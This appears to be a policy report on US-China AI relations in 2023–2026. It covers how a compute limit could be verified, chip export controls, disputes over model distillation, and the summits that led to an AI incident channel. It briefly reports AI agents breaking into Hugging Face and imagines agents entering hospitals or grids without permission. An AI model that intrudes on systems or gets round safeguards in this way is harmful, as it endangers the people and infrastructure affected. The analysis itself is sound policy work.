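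Inspectors could also visit data centres to count chips, check seals and look for undeclared equipment. But they can only visit places they know about, and they may learn secrets there. Katzke and Futerman draw on a study by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that the main obstacle to arms control is that a country has to reveal enough to reassure its rival but not enough to endanger itself. Keeping military AI and large training runs in separate buildings would reduce this problem.

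The methods of inspection are old, but neither country has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its AI data centres. The closest thing to a trial is Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given these evaluators the same access as employees, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. If American companies hesitate to show everything to American evaluators, they will be far more reluctant to show it to Chinese ones.

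Whistleblowers can reveal things that machines cannot, such as a secret research programme or an order to falsify records. A rule that protected and rewarded them would make it riskier to hide any large project. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier AI companies who report serious dangers. In China, an employee who reported a secret project to foreigners could face prosecution for revealing state secrets. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, and a small, loyal team may not include any.

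National intelligence is the most readily available method, because both governments already spy on each other. Intercepted messages, agents and hacked computers could reveal hidden sites or unusual purchases of chips. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, and the spies who check compliance can also steal the models. Intelligence services can also fail, and nobody outside them knows how much they miss.

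Governments would use several of these methods together. If three independent methods each had an even chance of catching a hidden project, the project would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. Real methods would be less independent, because a project in an unknown building might escape both satellites and inspectors. Baker and colleagues concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent approaches. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues were still asking the American government to speed up the development of verification technology.

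### Obstacles to reaching and keeping an agreement

Neither government wants to slow down. Trump has rejected the idea, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's version of it. Critics also doubt China's interest because Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, as Roussel and colleagues recount.

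Supporters can answer that neither government has yet offered the other equal limits, and that leaders may change their minds as the danger becomes clearer. Roussel and colleagues think this is already happening. They cite a 2025 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, and they point to the Bletchley Declaration and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and governments have not moved steadily in one direction. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025 and called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's first essay.

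A fixed limit on training compute would become less effective as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 500. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor many more buildings, including some that had nothing to do with frontier AI. MIRI proposes banning research that reduces the compute needed for training. That would be even harder to check, because researchers can work on an idea with a few chips or none.

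Katzke and Futerman accept that cheaper or more widely distributed training would make control harder. They expected superintelligence projects to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which matters because countries rarely agree to limit a technology when its military and civilian forms look alike. That expectation was more plausible in January 2025 than it is now, because the companies that use AI to speed up AI research also sell their models to the public and use the same data centres for both.

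The gain from cheating could also be very large. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 12 and pausing together is worth 10. Suppose that if a cheat is caught, both countries go back to racing and get 1. Cheating is then worse on average than pausing if the chance of detection is above 18 per cent. If racing alone were worth 100, the chance would have to be above 91 per cent. The three detection methods, each with even odds of success, together reach only 87.5 per cent. Katzke and Futerman would reply that nobody wins a prize of 100 by building a machine they can't control. But a leader who was confident of controlling it would ignore that danger and still expect to win the prize.

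A limit on training would not deal with models that already exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already built, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. Governments would need warnings and safeguards as well as limits, so the short list of shared dangers would remain useful under a treaty.

The United States may also be able to slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, because they can learn from American models, methods and published research. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies spent longer testing each new model before releasing it, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. Limits on the compute that American companies use would reduce the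 country's lead, but probably not eliminate it.

This leaves time for more safety testing, but only months, because Chinese companies would keep improving their models without American help. The case for an agreement is therefore stronger for a long pause than for a short delay before release.

### Claims that would settle the matter

The argument holds only if racing makes developers careless, as the Armstrong model assumes. The record so far is mixed, since OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach while racing Anthropic and others. A company may find it easier to pause after a public scandal than before one.

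The case for limits also depends on the extra time making AI safer. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to study current models. But researchers might learn less from a pause than he hopes if safety depends on observing models much stronger than the current ones.

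A limit on compute works only as long as dangerous progress requires many chips that can be located. New algorithms could change that, as could AI agents that improve AI without a large training run.

Finally, leaders in both countries have to believe that losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race. If they do, an agreement with imperfect checks might hold. If they think they can control whatever they build, their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and the checks would have to be better than any that exist in 2026.

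## Do chip controls help or hurt cooperation?

Dario Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's chips while it seeks Chinese cooperation on slowing AI. Whether it can do both depends on how the controls affect the Chinese government's willingness to accept limits. There are two opposed claims about this:

- **Pressure helps.** The controls keep Chinese developers behind, which gives the Chinese government a reason to seek limits on frontier AI that it would otherwise refuse.
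- **Pressure hurts.** The controls convince the Chinese government that American talk of safety is a means of holding China back, so it refuses limits that it might otherwise accept.

Scott Bessent came close to making the first claim when he said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, although he was explaining why China would talk, not why it would accept limits. Chinese officials' complaints about the controls suggest the second. Both claims could be true, since a government can want an agreement more while trusting the other side less.

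### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their processing score. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The rules also cover chips from foreign factories that use American technology, including the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips.

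From October 2022, companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia slowed the H800's connections to 400 gigabytes per second so that it could sell the chip to China without a licence, even though the H800 scored about three times the 4,800 threshold. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s.

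BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Without the density measure, buyers could have wired together many small chips that each fell below the limit. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese companies from buying through intermediaries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under a new threshold of 2,400. It was slow for training, but its fast memory suited it to running trained models.

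| Nvidia chip | Score | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; sales approved again from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Applications normally refused until January 2026, then judged case by case |

In January 2025, a week before he left office, President Biden extended the controls to almost the whole world. His "AI Diffusion Rule" put countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. One aim was to limit Chinese use of data centres abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was already a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. The Trump administration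 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it agreed to allow sales again. Nvidia then promised the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By that time Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and were discouraging people from buying it. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, whose processing performance is rated more than six times as high as the H20's.

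BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting the H200 and similar chips to China. Sales must not delay American orders, and shipments may not exceed half of what American customers receive. A US laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. These conditions protect American supply and security, but they don't require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or report incidents, so the United States relaxed a major control without using it to bargain for AI safety.

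### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Since 2023 they had needed a licence to buy advanced chips even for subsidiaries abroad, as BIS reminded exporters (Tolomia, 2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could own the chips and sell computing time to Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington might have left this option open on purpose, to keep customers for American technology, see what Chinese companies were doing and be able to threaten to cut off access later.

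BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced computing on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones.

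Twelve million points is about 750 H100 chips. At typical efficiency, these could perform roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵, so a company that stayed just under the limit would need about two years to repeat one. It could still split the work among unlinked data centres, though this would make training harder.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, so officials can apply the rule strictly or leniently without rewriting it.

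The rule's timing owed a lot to domestic politics. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials were investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Trump then lobbied for Huang's return, and Nvidia reinstated him a week after BIS released the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Because Bessent leads both the Treasury and the talks with China, this could look like a deliberate plan to combine pressure with negotiation, but no American official publicly offered to relax the rule in exchange for Chinese limits on AI.

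### Access to models and the distillation dispute

The American government has done much less to control models than to control chips. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the strongest closed models, but BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. The order was not aimed at China in particular and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by suspending access for everyone. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. They lifted the order after about two weeks, when Anthropic agreed to look for such risks and deal with them.

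Companies also impose restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese developers who want to distil them have to get round the ban. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since at least 2024. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) lists six: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*.

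The Chinese commerce ministry answered that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that distillation is common and not illegal in itself. The American complaint is stronger where companies used false accounts to break a supplier's terms.

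Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment, according to an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This suggests that the two governments could discuss the dispute, but by September the dispute had become a public quarrel.

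### China's countermeasures

China's strongest response has been to restrict mineral exports. Three days after the American chip rule of October 2023, the Chinese government announced that it would require export licences for some kinds of graphite, which battery makers need. In December 2024, after another set of American chip controls, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

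The most serious exchange came in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September BIS extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Some covered goods made abroad that contained as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the Chinese rules resembled American ones, for example in having a 50 per cent ownership test, and that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the blacklist rule.

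Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea three weeks later. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended the blacklist rule as part of the trade negotiations, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). This is good evidence that export controls can make a government bargain, but it does not show that American pressure leads to limits on AI. China applied much of the pressure, and the two governments mainly traded relief from each other's controls and tariffs.

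The Chinese government has also tried to reduce the country's dependence on American chips. In 2024 it set up a 344 billion yuan investment fund for the semiconductor industry, its third and largest. It has been unenthusiastic about the H20 and H200 as part of the same policy, because Chinese companies that buy Nvidia chips buy fewer from Huawei. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own industry. If he was right, the government was willing to accept less compute for a time to become more independent, which would make it harder for the United States to pressure China by controlling its access to chips.

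On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 of its own AI technologies. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that met any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best on measures such as performance, usage and safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold and that four had reached the parameter threshold. Companies could still sell foreigners access through apps and websites, and technology already public would be exempt. Exporters had to start registering transfers immediately.

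The ministry gave reasons familiar from American policy. It said it wanted to keep the technology under human control and away from "non-state actors" who might attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The first threshold also matches the one in Biden's revoked executive order, and the ministry said it had looked at international practice. Through their controls, the two rivals have thus arrived at a common number for identifying very large models, which could help if they ever negotiate shared standards.

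### How much have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have done the most damage to China's supply of advanced chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that one of Huawei's newest chips still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

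Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese laboratories were short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 12 times Alibaba's three-year AI budget. Chinese companies would probably still have less compute than American ones if Washington dropped every control, though the difference would be smaller.

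Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad and using smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips provided about 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The institute had also forecast that renting would provide nearly a third and smuggling 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

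These figures are uncertain because smuggling is hidden, but trade records provide a partial check. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although the gap does not prove smuggling.

Chip controls may strengthen the American position in a negotiation, but they may also make a limit on AI training harder to check, because smuggled chips would be missing from any register inspectors used.

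The November rule and the measures against distillation have begun to affect individual companies. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Both accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Developers are also finding ways to use less compute. That same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said performed as well as much larger ones.

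Much of the pressure from chip controls before November was weaker than the rules suggest. A congressional committee found that American officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Bessent's remark about few orders suggests that many of these chips may never have arrived. Still, the controls have never cut China off from advanced chips, so the steady gap of about half a year between Chinese models and the frontier does not show what a strict embargo would do.

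### What the timing shows

If new controls drove China away from talks, it should have stayed away at least once when Washington acted just before a meeting.

| American step | Next meeting on AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wider chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | 15 days |
| Cancelled licences to supply Huawei, 7 May 2024 | Dialogue in Geneva, 14 May 2024 | 7 days |
| Accusations of distillation, 8 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | Less than a month |
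| Rule on rented compute, 16 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 days |

China attended all four. It has broken off other talks with the United States over Taiwan, but so far it has not broken off AI talks over a new chip rule. This counts against the strongest form of the second claim, that controls make dialogue impossible.

China's attendance does not show that the chip controls led it to take part, because it might have attended anyway. The United States has had chip controls in place since the talks began, so there is no period without them for comparison. China also had other reasons to attend. Bletchley gave Chinese officials a chance to promote their own governance plan. In Shenzhen, China was hosting the APEC summit and could hardly boycott it, and Xi also had tariffs and the trade truce to discuss.

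Attending a meeting is also a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit, and a government could attend every one while still believing that safety talk is a trap. The two claims are about whether China would restrict its own frontier models, and none of these meetings produced an agreement to do that.

China's response to the November rule is more informative. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" that suppressed China's technological development, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, and the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. Yet a week later the commerce ministry agreed to keep its ban on mineral sales to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could escalate again if Washington went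 further. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) adds that Xi wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027.

The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Beijing needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and had a reason to protect Xi's relationship with Trump, according to The Straits Times. In her account, pressure makes China want a deal about chips. That supports only half of the first claim, because the United States would still have to make limits on AI a condition of that deal.

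Chinese statements are also weaker evidence for the second claim than they appear. Officials would condemn the controls even if they thought American safety concerns were sincere, because the controls hurt Chinese companies. Their rejection of Amodei's September proposal fits the claim better, but he was not speaking for the American government.

### Evidence that would decide between the claims

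The best test would be for the United States to propose equal, verifiable limits on training while keeping the controls, and then propose the same limits with some relief on chips. If China accepted the first offer, the controls would not have made agreement impossible, and records of the Chinese government's deliberations might show whether they had helped. If China accepted only the second, the relief might have reassured Chinese leaders that the limits were not a trap, or they might simply have wanted the chips. If China refused both, neither claim would explain much, because China would not want limits on those terms.

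The November rule may provide a rougher test. After the 17 February 2027 deadline, Chinese companies could lose much of their rented compute. If Chinese negotiators then asked for limits on training runs, which their government has not proposed before, the first claim would look stronger. The second would gain support if they suspended work on the AI incident channel and cited the chip rule as the reason. The trade truce is due to expire on 10 January, though, so a change in China's position might have more to do with tariffs.

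Researchers could also compare how Chinese officials respond to similar safety proposals from different sponsors. If the officials rejected a limit on AI training from an American supporter of chip controls but accepted it from a UN panel or a group that included Chinese scientists, that would suggest they distrusted the American sponsor's motives more than they disliked the limit.

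## What the two governments have agreed, and whether it has held

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The published text of these agreements would fit on one page, and none is a treaty.

### Woodside and Geneva: a promise and one round of talks

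Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the two governments. China's account also listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither government announced such a pledge.

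The talks took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024 Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led an American delegation to Geneva. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The two delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on their industry.

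The first round of talks kept the Woodside promise, but the two governments did not hold a second in Biden's remaining eight months in office. This was not a breach, because the presidents had not said how often the officials should meet.

### Lima: human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the position. It adds that the Geneva talks do not seem to have covered nuclear decisions.

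The United States had already promised in 2022, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise. The Lima agreement was therefore mostly a step by China. Its wording is narrower than the Western promise because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A computer could still analyse the radar warnings and recommend a launch, and a president with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation.

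Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement, so in that sense it has held. But outsiders cannot check whether either government is following it, because both keep their nuclear command systems highly secret.

### The gap, and the Beijing summit of May 2026

After Geneva, the two governments went 28 months without a formal dialogue on AI. The American administration changed, and the trade war of 2025 took up most of both governments' attention. When Trump met Xi in South Korea that October, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, but no talks followed. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* noted in May 2026 that little further cooperation had come after the nuclear statement.

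By then both governments had a new reason to talk, because Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for fear that hackers would exploit it. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

Five days later Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. But in the remarks that Xinhua published, he described the subject differently from the US government. He spoke of developing AI and improving its governance, and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

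### Washington, September 2026: two almost identical texts

The two governments began the new dialogue before their presidents announced it. He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the first session in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. The session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, a description that excludes the Geneva talks. But American officials called the November talks the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

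Moving AI into the trade talks has advantages. He Lifeng, a vice premier, far outranks the department head who went to Geneva, and the trade teams meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI dialogue, and the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House gave its account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet released late on Friday night. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. China's account of what was agreed on AI is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

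| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
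| The name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together, which makes the dialogue and the channel the most firmly documented agreements of 2026. The difference between "by" and "in" is small, but a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.

The disagreement over the name is more revealing, because it gives a reason to be careful with American accounts of what Xi has agreed to in private. On 28 September, Guo again spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said in November that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials went on saying "AI". Xi may only have been being polite to his host. Whatever he said, the Chinese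 government does not behave as if it had promised to use the term.

An official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' narrower sense could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent did not count.

Neither text limits AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He could accept an incident channel without changing that position.

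The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua mentions it separately from the eight points and does not connect it with AI. The memorandum could still help if an AI incident affected military networks, because the trade officials who run the AI dialogue do not command any forces.

### Shenzhen, November 2026: what each side said

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent, Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accompanied Trump, and Xi brought He Lifeng, Wang Yi and Cai Qi, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. This time the two governments did not publish matching texts on AI. The American account comes mostly from interviews and a press briefing.

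| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Trump: the two will "do some joint guardrails" | The countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks |
| Limits | Trump: at least minimal ones would be good | None mentioned |
| Human control | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control; no reference to military decisions |
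| The name | "Super intelligence" | "AI" |

Trump announced the guardrails at the White House on 20 November. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked him the day before what "minimal" limits meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

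The guardrails were a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. The Chinese account is compatible with them, because coordination to prevent risks could include rules, though it could equally mean more meetings.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first time all three had met. They agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, which added nothing definite to the Lima statement.

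### Is there an agreement on military decisions?

Bessent described the military understanding in three ways on CNBC on 20 November, according to The Straits Times. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

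These promises differ in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile. A rule about launching a major operation would cover neither that nor drones choosing their own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

No Chinese statement is known to confirm any of the three. VOA found nothing about the understanding in the written statements from the talks. The statement China's embassy in Washington issued after the summit covered only preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. In May, the Chinese foreign ministry took no more than five days to confirm Bessent's announcement of a dialogue. It apparently did not confirm the military understanding in the two weeks before 5 December.

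Bessent may still be right about what the presidents said. The Chinese defence ministry declared in March 2026 that relevant weapons must stay under human control, and Xi had already accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons in Lima. But Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, and the Americans may have taken it as an agreement about armies. The lists of attendees include no defence minister or general from either country. The presidents command their armed forces and could agree without those officials present, but somebody would have to turn the agreement into military orders.

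Existing policies leave room for disagreement about those orders. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China defined the autonomous weapons it would ban so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch.

Human involvement can also be a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. An officer who approves a hundred suggested targets in an hour may not be judging any of them independently. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

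### The November exchange and the Miami summit

UDN reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. There is no confirmation that it took place. If it did not, the governments might say that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the September text roughly that way, and neither government has defined "exchange".

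Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models, but neither government has announced that they did. Such an exchange would be a first step towards shared standards.

The G20 summit in Miami opens on 14 December, so by 5 December it had added nothing to what the two governments had agreed. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that Trump said that day that Xi would attend.

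### What an incident channel needs

The September texts give no details of how the channel will work. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the channel's scope and operation were still unclear. It described the two sides as having agreed in principle to "explore" such an arrangement, which is weaker than the official promise to establish one. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* reports that in early December neither government had said whether the channel was operating.

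**Reports from companies.** Governments can only pass on warnings they have received. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long in a crisis between nuclear powers, and a state emergency office does not conduct foreign policy. China sets much shorter deadlines for victims of cyberattacks. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had to report serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours.

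Any arrangement for reporting AI incidents needs a threshold for what to report. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash. Important warnings will get lost if officials report everything, but a call made only after a disaster will come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. Officials did not have to know the cause before calling. An AI version could cover any AI agent that enters another country's hospitals, power grids or government networks without permission, even if nobody yet knows why.

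Bessent and He Lifeng are the obvious people to put at each end of a political call, but neither would know what an AI agent had done inside a computer network. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a cyber channel with several levels. Technical teams exchanged data about attacks, round-the-clock centres passed on urgent messages, and a telephone line connected a White House official with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. For an AI channel between the United States and China, the technical staff might come from CAISI, the American cybersecurity agency and the Cyberspace Administration of China. Washington and Beijing have not said who will staff it.

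Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". A channel that required presidential approval for each call would not reduce that need.

**Protection of secrets.** An American warning could reveal how well a model hacks or which software flaw it used, and a Chinese reply could reveal how investigators detect intruders. The two governments would need to agree not to use warnings for spying or as evidence in a lawsuit, and either could break that promise without anyone noticing. Their record on such promises is poor. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases and promised not to steal commercial secrets. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

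On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, proposed a hotline between Western countries and China. It would let governments warn each other and check information while the cause of an incident was still unclear. She also proposed independent tests of AI products before release and a system for reporting incidents.

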